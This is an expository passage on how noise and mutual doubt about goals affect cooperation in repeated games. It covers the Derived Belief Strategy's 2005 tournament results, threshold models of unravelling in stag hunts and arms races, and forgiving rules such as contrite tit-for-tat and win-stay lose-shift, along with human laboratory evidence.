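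South can also misjudge North's goal by considering too few possibilities. If South considers only that North is seeking the best joint result or trying to exploit South, it will attribute everything North does to one of those two goals, even though North might be saving its bandwidth for a third program.

Adding more types helps, but nobody can list every possible partner. Albrecht and colleagues propose that the agent also test its favoured type against the evidence during the game. Bayes' rule only compares the types with one another, whereas their test checks whether the actions so far look like what the favoured type would produce. The test was accurate in their experiments. It can show that the agent's model is wrong, but it doesn't provide a better one.

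Albrecht and colleagues worked out conditions under which an agent can still complete its task, even optimally, when its list of the other agent's possible types is wrong. For example, if South thinks North is playing tit-for-tat but North is playing grim trigger, South's best choice is still to cooperate. The mistake hurts South only if it defects, perhaps by accident, and then expects North to return to cooperation, which a grim trigger player never does.

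### The Derived Belief Strategy

Au and Nau's Derived Belief Strategy, first described in *Accident or Intention* (2006), is a program that learns its partner's rules as it plays and treats any departure from them as a possible accident. The idea came from a British officer's story about the First World War. When a salvo landed near British and German soldiers standing in the open, the British started swearing, and a German climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blame the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau argue that the apology was convincing because it fitted the German infantry's earlier behaviour.

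The program starts by assuming that its partner plays tit-for-tat. If the partner then reacts the same way several times in a row in one of the four situations described earlier (three times in Au and Nau's illustration), the program adopts that reaction as a firm rule, such as "after we both cooperate, my partner cooperates". Where it has neither a firm rule nor a starting assumption, it uses an average of the partner's past reactions, with more weight on recent ones.

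When the partner breaks a firm rule, the program keeps the rule and starts counting violations. A single action that fits the rule resets the count to zero. If the count passes a threshold (four in the most successful version), the program concludes that its partner has changed its policy and starts to learn new rules. It continues to plan with the old rules until new evidence contradicts them, so that its behaviour does not change too suddenly.

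To choose an action, the program searches through the possible futures. Let *p* be the probability that the partner will cooperate in the current situation, according to the rules learned so far. Let *V* with two letters stand for the best total the program can expect from the rounds that follow, where the first letter is its own action and the second its partner's. With the usual payoffs, the two options are worth

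cooperate: *p*(3 + *V*CC) + (1 − *p*)(0 + *V*CD)

defect: *p*(5 + *V*DC) + (1 − *p*)(1 + *V*DD)

and the program picks the larger. It calculates these values backwards from a point 60 rounds ahead. A full tree of possible futures has more than a billion branches after 15 rounds. But because the program assumes that its partner's rules will stay the same and depend only on the last round, it needs just four values for each future round.

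Suppose South had been running this program. By round ten, it has a firm rule that North cooperates after both of them cooperate. The missing file breaks the rule, so the count goes to one, but South still expects North to behave as before. Against a tit-for-tat partner, the search selects cooperation whatever happened last, so South sends its file in round eleven. North, which has seen no defection by South, also sends, and the long alternation never begins. In round twelve, North again cooperates after joint cooperation, and the count returns to zero.

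Au and Nau set the threshold at four because consecutive accidents are more common than one might expect. With 10 per cent noise and 200 rounds, a player has an 84 per cent chance of suffering accidents in two consecutive rounds at some point, and a 16 per cent chance of three in a row. Such a run could mislead an agent that relied on averages. The high threshold makes the program slower to respond when its partner really has changed. Au and Nau accept this delay because, in their experience, cooperation is hard to restore once both players are defecting.

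The program's settings are worth checking before reuse, because the version in the Axelrod library, a public collection of strategies for this game, looks 5 rounds ahead instead of 60 and drops a rule at the fourth violation instead of the fifth. Its documentation suggests lowering the thresholds when noise increases. This conflicts with Au and Nau's argument, because more noise produces more clusters of accidents and therefore requires more tolerance.

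### How it did in competition

Au and Nau entered nine versions of their program in the noisy part of the 2005 Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma competition. In each of five runs, each of the 165 programs played 200 rounds against every other, with 10 per cent execution noise. Their best version came third, averaging 408.0 points a game. Seven of the nine finished in the top ten, and all nine in the top 25. Tit-for-two-tats came 30th with 388.4 points, and tit-for-tat came 33rd with 388.2.

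The two programs that finished higher, with 433.8 and 414.1 points, each belonged to a team of 20 programs. The other 19 in each team were "slaves" that recognised their "master" by its opening moves, let it exploit them and defected against everyone else. The two teams averaged 379.9 and 351.7 points per program. In *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*, Au (2006) recalculated the results with fewer slaves. His program overtook the runner-up once he removed three slaves from each team, and the winner once he removed nine.

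The best version had an advantage because it achieved mutual cooperation about as often as tit-for-two-tats, which is more forgiving than tit-for-tat, but partners exploited it less often. Against the 105 programs that didn't belong to such teams, it reached mutual cooperation in 54 per cent of rounds, compared with 33 per cent for tit-for-tat and 55 per cent for tit-for-two-tats. It cooperated while its partner defected in 15 per cent of rounds, compared with 20 per cent for each of the other two.

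Au and Nau also entered a program that learned from weighted averages without trying to detect noise. It finished around 30th in three runs and around 70th in the other two. This suggests the noise detection made a difference, but that program also had a different rule for forgiving, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise detection.

The best program by another entrant outside the three teams scored 397.2, less than 3 per cent below the top independent program. Au had entered 20 programs, which cooperated well with one another. To see whether this explained the result, he removed most of them from the calculation. His best version's average score fell, but it still cooperated steadily with many programs by other people.

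The competition also suited the method, since most programs for this game follow fixed rules. Nay and Gilligan observe that people rarely follow such rules strictly, and when a partner has no firm rules, the program has nothing to compare a strange action with. The strategy has done well in later noisy tournaments, but those were also between programs. Au, Kraus and Nau later turned the noise detection into a separate component that can be added to any existing strategy, and tested it in tournaments of two other games.

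### A wrong estimate of the noise

In the example with two types, South's belief after the same missing file ranged from 0.02 to 0.78, depending on the noise rate South assumed. Hutter suggests that an agent that doesn't know the rate can estimate it by comparing its intended actions with what actually happened. This works only if the agent can see its own accidents and its partner has them equally often.

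In the 2005 competition, programs couldn't see their own accidents, which made a tit-for-tat partner look less reliable than it was. With 5 per cent noise, when a program means to cooperate, such a partner will seem to defect without cause on the next move 9.5 per cent of the time. About half of these defections are the partner's own accidents, and the rest are replies to accidental defections that the program doesn't know it made.

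Another of Hutter's programs can perform badly if its estimate of the noise rate is wrong. It counts the times its partner has defected after it cooperated, and keeps cooperating as long as this count is less than two standard deviations above what noise alone would produce. Otherwise, it plays ordinary tit-for-tat. Suppose the true noise rate is 5 per cent and the program has cooperated 100 times. An innocent partner will have defected by accident about five times. With the correct rate, the program tolerates up to nine defections. If it assumes 0.1 per cent, it tolerates none and will probably retaliate against an innocent partner. If it assumes 20 per cent, it tolerates 27, so a partner could add about 22 deliberate defections to its accidental ones without retaliation.

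### A partner that changes during the game

An agent that assumes its partner's type is fixed can become too sure of it. Suppose South starts out 90% confident that North plays tit-for-tat, and watches North cooperate 100 times. Each of those rounds nearly doubles the odds that North is playing tit-for-tat rather than choosing at random. If North then changed its policy, South's confidence in tit-for-tat would fall below 50% only after 29 unprovoked defections in a row.

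South can avoid this by allowing for the chance that North has switched. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2013) did this in games against people, who may switch between several simple ways of playing. The Derived Belief Strategy has a similar safeguard. It takes no more violations to overturn a rule that has held for 150 rounds than one that has held for five.

Giving more weight to recent rounds also helps, but it makes an agent more sensitive to accidental defections. With Au and Nau's weighting, one defection after a long period of cooperation would cut the estimated chance of cooperation from 1 to 0.75. With Hutter's weighting, the estimate would fall only to about 0.99, but the agent would take far longer to notice a real change.

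Au and Nau's program also assumes that its partner's rules will never change. They admit that this assumption is false too, because the program's own actions may change those rules. They found that the program still chose fairly good moves, but it is less likely to do so against a partner that is also trying to infer intentions.

### A partner that disguises its defections

Au and Nau point out that a "hypocrite" could exploit their program by playing tit-for-tat most of the time and occasionally defecting for no reason. The program can't distinguish these defections from accidents. Since one cooperative action resets the count, a hypocrite that spaces out its defections can keep the count below the threshold indefinitely.

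An agent can catch some partners that pass off deliberate defections as accidents by keeping a total of defections, as Hutter's program does. If accidents happen 5 per cent of the time and a partner defects 10 per cent of the time, the excess will usually pass two standard deviations after about 76 rounds of cooperation. A partner that defects 6 per cent of the time can expect to go unnoticed for about 1,900 rounds. Hutter shows that the rate of extra defections the program tolerates shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, so such a partner gains almost nothing in a long enough game, though it may never be caught in a short one.

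Counting missing files can't expose a partner that has reliable equipment and defects as often as everyone expects accidents to happen. If North's transfers never fail and it withholds one file in twenty on purpose, it will have as many missing files as an honest partner with 5 per cent noise. South could check whether the missing files are mostly those that take the most resources to send, because real faults should be no more common among those files. If North chooses at random which files to withhold, that check will also fail, and South would need evidence from outside the game, such as a log of North's transfers that North can't alter.

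## Predicting when doubt on both sides ends cooperation

So far, South has done most of the guessing, while North followed a rule. When both agents doubt each other, cooperation can end in two ways. Errors can start a cycle of retaliation between agents that both meant well. The agents can also refuse to cooperate without any errors, because each is unsure what the other wants and knows that the other is unsure too. A tester has to distinguish the two cases because more reliable equipment helps only in the first.

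### Two tit-for-tat players under constant noise

Tit-for-tat has no beliefs, so it shows the effect of errors alone. After any round, two tit-for-tat players are in one of four states: both cooperated, only North did, only South did, or neither did. Without errors, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each last forever, and the two one-sided states alternate.

If each action goes wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other, a round passes without error with probability 0.9025. The probability that only North errs is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and it is the same for South. Both err with probability 0.0025.

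| Last round | Next: both cooperate | Next: only North | Next: only South | Next: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| Only North cooperated | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| Only South cooperated | 0.0475 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| Neither cooperated | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 |

Each row must add up to 1, but here each column does too. If the pair has a one-quarter chance of being in each state, its chance of being in any given state a round later is one quarter of that state's column total, which is again one quarter. Since errors can take the pair from any state to any other, its chances approach this even split wherever it starts. The columns add up to 1 at every error rate, so any rate above zero has the same long-run effect. Each player's average payoff falls from 3 to (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.25.

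Mahadew and Shock credit Molander (1985) with showing that even tiny error rates ruin tit-for-tat's cooperation. In *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kim, Choi and Baek (2021) calculated the long-run shares for all 16 fixed rules that respond only to the last round. Three of those rules nearly always cooperate with a copy of themselves when errors are rare, so tit-for-tat's cooperation breaks down because of how it responds to an error.

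A lower error rate delays the decline without changing where it ends. North's action copies South's from the round before, which copied North's from the round before that. Play therefore consists of two separate chains of copies, and each chain flips between cooperation and defection whenever an error occurs. The chance that both players cooperate in round *t* is

¼ × (1 + (1 − 2ε)^*t*)²

At 5 per cent noise, the chance that two tit-for-tat agents both cooperate is 45 per cent in round 10 and 31 per cent in round 20. At 0.1 per cent noise, it is still 70 per cent in round 200, so a short test could easily make tit-for-tat look robust.

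### When both agents infer intentions

Mahadew and Shock's agent, which infers its partner's intentions, did well against tit-for-tat, but two copies of it can do much worse against each other.

The agent knows the error rate. To learn how its partner responds, it counts the partner's apparent reactions to each pair of intended actions and turns the counts into probabilities. Every count starts at one, so the agent doesn't rule out any reaction in advance. The most important of these probabilities, *p*, is the chance that the partner means to cooperate again after both meant to cooperate. When planning, the agent gives extra weight to actions that would teach it about its partner. Without this extra weight, the agents failed to sustain cooperation at any substantial noise level.

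To predict when cooperation fails, Mahadew and Shock consider an agent that has seen *k* defections in *h* rounds and weighs two explanations. Either the partner meant to cooperate every time, so each defection was an accident with probability ε, or it meant to defect every time, so each defection had a probability of 1 − ε. Under either explanation, *k* follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *h* tosses of a biased coin. The friendly explanation starts with a probability of *p*^*h*, and the hostile one gets the rest. The agent should blame noise as long as *k* is below

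½ × [*h* + ln(*p*^*h* ÷ (1 − *p*^*h*)) ÷ ln((1 − ε) ÷ ε)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the agent excuses defections in up to half the rounds. The second term raises or lowers this limit according to how much the agent trusted its partner beforehand.

The agents looked five rounds ahead. After 500 rounds, the average *p* was 0.954 at 5 per cent noise, 0.907 at 10 per cent and 0.761 at 15 per cent. With these values, the formula allows two defections in five rounds at all three noise levels. The test stays accurate even at 15 per cent noise, where a friendly partner would stay within the limit 97.3 per cent of the time and a hostile one 2.7 per cent.

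As noise rises, the chance that the partner keeps meaning to cooperate for all five rounds, *p*^5, falls from 0.79 to 0.61 and then to 0.26. Mahadew and Shock put the critical noise threshold where this chance drops below one half, which is between 10 and 15 per cent noise. Above that threshold, an agent expects hostility within its planning window, however well it can recognise accidents.

They ran 30 games of 5,000 rounds at each noise level, and repeated the games with agents that began with different expectations. The table shows how often both agents cooperated. Its second column gives the highest rate possible at each noise level, (1 − ε)², which two agents would reach if they always meant to cooperate.

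| Noise | Most that noise allows | Neutral at the start | Expecting reciprocity | Expecting defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 79% | 87% | 89% |
| 10% | 81% | 62% | 80% | 71% |
| 15% | 72% | 26% | 71% | 14% |

Cooperation between the neutral agents collapsed near the predicted threshold, and its rates were almost equal to *p*^5. Mahadew and Shock warn that three points are too few to establish a rule. A simpler agent that recorded only actions declined gradually as noise rose, and at 15 per cent noise it scored higher than the agent that inferred intentions.

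Cooperation collapses through a cascade. Suppose noise is 10 per cent, both agents mean to cooperate, and North defects by accident. With *p* at 0.907, South puts the chance that North meant well at 0.52, which is barely enough for South to excuse the defection. Another accident soon afterwards can lead South to defect on purpose. North correctly concludes that South meant it and retaliates, and South correctly concludes the same about North. Both add these hostile reactions to their counts, which lowers *p* and makes them less willing to excuse the next accident. At 15 per cent noise, South would put the chance that North meant well at only 0.36 after the first accident.

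This cascade can't happen against an agent that follows a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat. Two agents that inferred intentions also showed no sharp collapse in cooperation in a stag hunt, where nobody gains by exploiting a cooperative partner.

### How far to trust the threshold

The prediction depends on several assumptions that may not hold for other agents. One is that the partner was either friendly in all five rounds or hostile in all five. At 10 per cent noise, the formula gives the hostile explanation a starting probability of 0.39. But if the partner intends to defect in 9.3 per cent of rounds, independently each time, it will intend to defect in every round of fewer than one in 100,000 five-round windows.

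Mahadew and Shock checked whether it matters that the partner may have meant to defect in only some rounds, and concluded that it does not while cooperation lasts. However, their check starts from a limit of one defection, whereas their formula gives two. With the learned values of *p*, allowing for mixed intentions lowers the limit to one defection at 5 per cent noise. At 10 per cent noise, a single defection makes it slightly more likely than not that the partner meant to defect at least once.

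How the agents count reactions may also cause some of the trouble. Each agent groups its partner's reactions by what the two of them intended. If North defects by accident and South retaliates, North records that South turned hostile after both meant to cooperate, even though North can see that its own action went wrong. This resembles the earlier case in which South forgot that it had provoked a defection. A partner that retaliated after every accident would bring *p* to 0.95 at 5 per cent noise and 0.90 at 10 per cent, which is close to what the agents learned.

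The formula also implies that cooperation is more fragile between agents that plan further ahead. With *p* at 0.907, *p*^10 is 0.38, so agents that look ten rounds ahead should fail to cooperate at 10 per cent noise. Yet in the trial games that Mahadew and Shock used to choose their settings, pairs of such agents both cooperated in 74 per cent of rounds, as often as agents that looked three or five rounds ahead. The agents that looked ten rounds ahead may have learned a higher *p*, but the paper gives *p* only for agents that look five rounds ahead.

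How often the agents revised their probabilities mattered far more. At 5 per cent noise, agents that looked five rounds ahead both cooperated in 82 per cent of rounds if they revised every 50 rounds, but in 16 per cent if they revised every 5. Mahadew and Shock used the 50-round interval in the main games between copies because it gave the best average score. The threshold of 10 to 15 per cent therefore applies to agents that revise rarely, and those that revise often can stop cooperating at much lower noise.

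Agents' starting expectations also matter. At 15 per cent noise, agents that began by expecting reciprocity came within about one percentage point of the highest cooperation rate possible at that noise level, so nearly all the cooperation they lost was a direct effect of the noise. Cooperation can therefore survive this much noise even when both agents infer intentions.

Game length may also matter. At 10 per cent noise, neutral agents with the same settings cooperated 74 per cent of the time in trial games of 1,000 rounds and about 62 per cent in games of 5,000. This would make sense if pairs that stop cooperating rarely start again, though Mahadew and Shock ran only five trial games per setting.

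### Doubt about goals without any errors

Now suppose that every action takes effect and everyone sees it correctly. Two agents play the earlier stag hunt, with 4 for a shared stag and 0 for a lone stag hunter, but hunting hare now gives each agent a safe payoff that only it knows. Both agents know that each safe payoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 5.

An agent that expects its partner to hunt stag with probability *q* will hunt stag too if 4*q* is more than its safe payoff. Only the quarter of agents whose safe payoff is above 4 prefer safety whatever their partner does.

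An agent might therefore expect the other 75 per cent to hunt stag. But then stag is worth only 4 × 0.75 = 3 on average, so agents with safe payoffs between 3 and 4 prefer safety too, which leaves 50 per cent hunting stag. Stag is now worth 2, which leaves 25 per cent. It is then worth 1, which is no better than the lowest safe payoff, so nobody hunts stag.

In 56 per cent of pairs (0.75 × 0.75), both agents would rather share a stag than take their safe payoffs. If those safe payoffs are close to 1, each agent gives up almost 3 by taking them. Neither agent is greedy, and neither has misread the other's behaviour, because they reason before anyone acts.

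The agents don't have to be clever for this to happen. In a large population that starts out optimistic, agents that simply respond to the cooperation rate they saw last time would go through the same four steps.

The result changes if everyone knows that half the agents have a safe payoff of 1, while the other half's safe payoffs are still spread evenly from 1 to 5. Agents with a safe payoff of 1 hunt stag whenever *q* is above 25 per cent.

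| Step | Safe payoffs range from 1 to 5 | Half the agents have a safe payoff of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone expects stag | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 81.3% |
| 3 | 25% | 78.1% |
| 4 | 0% | 76.6% |
| Where it settles | 0% | 75% |

If agents expect 75 per cent to hunt stag, stag is worth 3, so all of the agents at 1 and half of the others choose it, which is 75 per cent of agents, as expected. This outcome depends on where expectations start. If everyone begins by expecting less than 25 per cent of agents to hunt stag, nobody will.

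### The arms-race model of Baliga and Sjöström

A quarter of the agents in this example always prefer safety, but far fewer can be enough to end cooperation. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) model two governments that simultaneously decide whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that doesn't build while the other does loses *d*. Building alone brings a gain of μ. Building also has a cost, *c*, and each government knows only its own. Every possible cost is below *d*, so a government that is sure the other will build also builds. A government whose cost is below μ builds whatever the other does.

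Let *F*(*c*) be the chance that a government's cost is *c* or less. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if

*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*

then both governments always build, even if μ is so small that almost nobody has a cost below it. They call this the multiplier condition. The left side is what a government with cost *c* can expect to lose by staying unarmed if everyone with a lower cost builds. Whenever that loss is at least as large as the cost of building, each group that decides to build gives the group with slightly higher costs a reason to build as well.

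The condition holds when costs are spread evenly from zero upwards. It fails if low costs are rare enough, because a government with a high cost then has little to fear from governments with lower costs. In the stag hunt, the agents with a safe payoff of 1 had the same effect. They would lose 3 by playing safe if their partner hunted stag, so a moderate risk didn't change their choice.

Cooperation in the stag hunt can also collapse when very few agents prefer safety whatever their partner does. If safe payoffs are spread evenly from 1 to 4.03, only 1 per cent of agents have this preference. Expected cooperation still falls to zero, but it takes 13 steps instead of 4.

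The arms race differs from the stag hunt in that every government wants the other to stay unarmed, whether or not it builds weapons itself, while an agent that takes its safe payoff in the stag hunt doesn't care what its partner does. This difference doesn't affect the unravelling, but it gives every government a reason to sound peaceful once they can talk.

The unravelling requires doubt on both sides. Suppose everyone knows that North's safe payoff is 1, while South's could still be anywhere from 1 to 5. If South expects North to hunt stag, there is a 75 per cent chance that South will hunt it too. Stag is then worth 3 to North, more than its safe payoff, so North hunts stag as South expected. Baliga and Sjöström find the same for the governments in their model when governments that always build are rare.

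### Kydd's model of mistrust

In work that led to his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled states as either security seekers, which want peace, or greedy states, which want war. Each state knows its own kind and has to judge how likely the other is to be greedy.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, present a simple version. Two peaceful states each get 1 and two hostile ones get 0. A security seeker gets *g*, which is less than 1, if it attacks a peaceful state, and loses *l* if it stays peaceful under attack. Peace is possible only if each state thinks the other is greedy with a probability of at most

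(1 − *g*) ÷ (1 − *g* + *l*)

The original stag hunt, with a safe payoff of 2, has *g* = 0 and *l* = 1, so the limit is one half. When the lone hunter gets −6, *l* is 4 and the limit is one fifth. These limits match the earlier results, in which a hunter needed to be more than 50 per cent confident in its partner in the first case and more than 80 per cent in the second.

If only 1 per cent of states are greedy, security seekers can cooperate in both of these cases. Baliga and Sjöström point out that nothing spreads in Kydd's model because all security seekers have the same payoffs. No state is almost greedy, so a few greedy states have no one to tip over first. (War can still happen if everyone expects it.)

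Above the limit, one side's good reputation isn't enough to sustain cooperation. Even if everyone knows that North wants peace, North will arm if it thinks South is probably greedy. South foresees this and arms too, even if it also wants peace.

If a tester gives every agent one of two sets of instructions, the setup is close to Kydd's model. If instructions or payoffs vary by degrees, Baliga and Sjöström's model fits better, and a handful of hostile agents may be more dangerous than in Kydd's. There is little evidence about either model from real pairs. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, note that there are few empirical studies of when two well-meaning sides can build trust.

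Cooperation can fail even when each side is certain that the other is trustworthy. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* by Acharya and Ramsay (2013), two countries face either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on whether military technology favours attack. Each gets a slightly inaccurate private reading of the technology. A country whose reading only just indicates a stag hunt thinks there is about an even chance that the other country's reading is lower and that the other may therefore defect. If defecting is the less risky choice, the first country defects too. This gives a country with a slightly higher reading the same reason to defect, and so on up the scale, until no reading is high enough for cooperation. Acharya and Ramsay treat these chains of belief about belief as a metaphor for leaders' fears, and don't claim that leaders reason this way.

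### Errors combined with doubt about goals

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study agents that doubt each other's goals and sometimes misread each other's moves. In their model, two sides play many rounds and take turns moving first. Each side is either normal or permanently hostile. The second mover occasionally mistakes a peaceful move for a hostile one, but never the reverse.

If both sides know about every misreading, two normal sides eventually reach lasting peace. A side that knows the other misread its move understands why the other has turned hostile and keeps making peaceful moves until the other reads one correctly.

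When only the observer knows what it saw, a single misreading in the first round can lead to permanent conflict. Suppose South mistakes North's peaceful move for a hostile one and responds with hostility when it is South's turn to move first. North doesn't know about the misreading, so it becomes more suspicious of South and turns hostile too. South then sees the hostility it expected. This happens when one apparently hostile move is enough to destroy trust and both sides consider only the current round's payoff, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume.

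Mahadew and Shock's agents both see every executed action, so North would know that South had seen it defect. Cooperation still collapses, perhaps because neither agent considers what the other believes about it.

Rarer mistakes don't always help cooperation much. In another version, each side remembers only the other's latest move. Conflict ends from time to time because a side that inherits it knows it may have begun with a mistake long ago. But when mistakes are rare, an apparently hostile move is stronger evidence of hostility, so the sides wait longer before they try cooperating again.

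For example, suppose each side has a 5 per cent chance of being hostile, and *l* is 1. If a side misreads 1 per cent of peaceful moves, two normal sides try again every 6 rounds and spend about 3.4 per cent of rounds in conflict. If a side misreads 0.1 per cent, they try again only every 55 rounds and still spend about 2.8 per cent of rounds in conflict.

Kydd concluded that tragic spirals between security seekers are probably a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. In this example, conflicts between two normal sides account for a fifth to a quarter of all conflict at both error rates. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that Kydd's conclusion holds for a single encounter but can fail in a long relationship.

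### What to estimate before running agents

A tester can calculate two benchmarks from the error rate ε. The first is the share of rounds in which both agents cooperate if they always mean to, which is (1 − ε)². The second is how far cooperation will have fallen by the end of the planned test if the agents copy every error, which the tit-for-tat formula gives. The tester should also establish whether each agent finds out about its own accidental moves and what its partner saw, because this can determine whether the pair recovers.

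A tester can measure an agent's tolerance by pairing it with a scripted partner that cooperates for a long time and then defects once, twice or three times within five rounds. Suppose the agent retaliates after two defections. At 5 per cent noise, an innocent partner has a 2.3 per cent chance of defecting by accident at least twice in any five rounds. A 200-round game contains 40 separate blocks of five rounds, and the chance that this happens in at least one of them is about 60 per cent. The tester should repeat the trial after different amounts of cooperation to see how fast the agent's trust changes. The tester should also run copies of the agent against each other, because a scripted partner can't start a cascade.

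To predict unravelling, the tester needs to know what share of agents would cooperate at each level of expected cooperation. The tester could tell each agent that its partner will hunt stag with a probability of 90 per cent, then 80 per cent, and so on, and record the share that choose stag each time. If that share is always lower than the stated probability, optimistic expectations will unravel to zero. Otherwise, they should settle at the highest probability that equals the share choosing stag. An average payoff or average level of trust can't replace these shares, because a small group with strong reasons to play safe may be enough to start the unravelling.

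The tester should measure what agents believe about one another's goals separately from the goals themselves. If every agent had a safe payoff of 1 but they all took it for granted that safe payoffs range evenly from 1 to 5, they would all choose the safe option. Cooperation also depends on how many steps ahead agents reason. In the first round of that stag hunt, agents that stop after one step would cooperate 75 per cent of the time, and those that stop after two would cooperate 50 per cent of the time. If they then adjust to what they see, their cooperation could fall to zero within a few rounds.

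## Choosing how to answer an apparent betrayal

South has to act in round eleven, usually before it can find out why North's file is missing. Game theorists have proposed several simple rules for this situation. They differ in how quickly a pair recovers from an accident and how much a partner can gain by defecting on purpose.

A tit-for-tat player retaliates after one defection, while a tit-for-two-tats player waits for two in a row. A generous tit-for-tat player forgives each defection with a fixed probability, a rule that Hutter credits to Molander.

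Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player who defects without cause loses its good standing and regains it by cooperating. Until then, its partner can defect against it without losing its own good standing. A contrite player cooperates unless it is in good standing and its partner isn't.

Win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, does not depend on who was to blame. The player repeats an action that earned 3 or 5 points and changes one that earned 0 or 1, so it cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round and defects otherwise.

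### One accident under five rules

Suppose North and South follow the same rule and cooperate every round until North defects by accident in round ten. In the table, C means cooperate and D means defect, with North's action first. The last column compares the pair's combined score with the 6 points a round they would earn from unbroken cooperation.

| Rule | Round 10 | Round 11 | Round 12 | Round 13 | Points the pair loses |
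|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D | 1 a round until another error |
| Tit-for-two-tats | D, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D or C, C | D, C or C, C | C, D or C, C | 3 on average |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C | 2 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | 5 |

The generous players in this table forgive one defection in three, so each defection has a two-thirds chance of provoking another. On average, two retaliations follow the accidental defection before someone forgives.

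The rules also divide the loss differently. Under contrite tit-for-tat, each player earns 5 over rounds ten and eleven instead of 6, so they share the loss from North's accident equally. Under win-stay lose-shift, North still earns 6 and South earns only 1.

### How generous a player can afford to be

If South forgives too often, North can profit from defecting. With *T* for the temptation, *R* for the reward, *P* for the punishment and *S* for the sucker's payoff, the highest safe probability of forgiving is

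min{1 − (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*) ÷ (*T* − *P*)}

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first term is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the second is 2/4 = 1/2, so the smaller is 1/3.

The first term protects against a partner that defects once and then cooperates again. North gains 2 from the defection. If South forgives with probability *g*, North then loses 3 with probability 1 − *g*. North has no expected net gain as long as 3(1 − *g*) is at least 2, so *g* can be at most one third.

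The second term protects against a partner that always defects. Such a partner gets 5 when South forgives and 1 when South doesn't, which averages 1 + 4*g*. As long as *g* is at most one half, that is no better than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

At exactly one third, North breaks even on a single defection, so a cautious designer might choose a slightly lower figure. The formula also assumes a long game in which errors are very rare. If each player's actions go wrong 5 per cent of the time, the limit falls to about 0.29, and at 10 per cent it falls to 0.23. Errors lower the limit because South will sometimes defect whatever North does, so South's response depends less on North's behaviour.

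### Why contrition needs an agreed record

Contrite players recover from North's accident because both know that North caused it, so North accepts the retaliation.

Now suppose North's file arrives in round ten but South's software misses it. South thinks North has lost its good standing and withholds its own file in round eleven. North doesn't know about the misreading, so it sees an unprovoked defection and withholds in round twelve. South believes the quarrel ended in round eleven, when North cooperated, so it sends its file in round twelve and sees what looks like another unprovoked defection. The two alternate defections as tit-for-tat players would, each believing the other is at fault. Boyd and Mathew propose arbitration, which can give both sides the same account of what happened.

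The other forgiving rules don't need this agreement. Tit-for-two-tats players ignore a single misreading, and generous players forgive it as often as they forgive a real defection. Under win-stay lose-shift, South defects in round eleven. Both players notice that their actions differed, so both defect in round twelve, and cooperation returns in round thirteen.

Contrition also works best when both players use it. Wu and Axelrod studied execution errors and found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Among players that had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation.

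A contrite North paired with an ordinary tit-for-tat South shows why this might be. If North defects by accident, it accepts South's retaliation, and both cooperate from round twelve. But if South defects by accident, North retaliates, South copies the retaliation, and the long alternation begins. A generous North would eventually forgive after either accident.

### What people do when actions go wrong

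In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber let 384 people at a Harvard laboratory choose their own responses. The basic rules were the same as in Rand and colleagues' study of hidden and visible intentions, described earlier, which later reused three of these groups. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the group.

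In most groups, a computer reversed one choice in eight. Players knew when the computer had reversed their own choice, but not whether a partner's defection was deliberate. Two other groups, in which cooperating gave the partner 8, had an error rate of one in sixteen or no errors. The table covers the last four games of each session.

| Partner's gain | Error rate | Cooperated overall | Cooperated after partner's first defection | Cooperated again after retaliating |
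|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 5 | 1 in 8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 8 | 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 8 | 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 8 | None | 78% | 42% | 19% |

(The paper's text gives 17 per cent instead of 29 for leniency in the first group.)

Players let a first defection go unpunished more often when it could have been an accident, and many said afterwards that this was their reason. They were somewhat more lenient when one choice in sixteen went wrong than when one in eight did. Fudenberg and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

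Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which mixture of 20 candidate strategies best explained players' intended choices, allowing for slips. When cooperating gave the partner 8 and one choice in eight went wrong, about 20 per cent of players seemed to use tit-for-two-tats. Another 12 per cent retaliated twice after two defections, 9 per cent retaliated after three, and 11 per cent stopped cooperating for good after three consecutive rounds containing a defection. Only 7 per cent used ordinary tit-for-tat, and 23 per cent always defected.

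Nobody seemed to use win-stay lose-shift in any of the groups with an error rate of one in eight. In theory, two players using it could sustain cooperation when the partner's gain was 8, but the strategy requires cooperating after both have defected, which Fudenberg and colleagues had suspected people would find strange.

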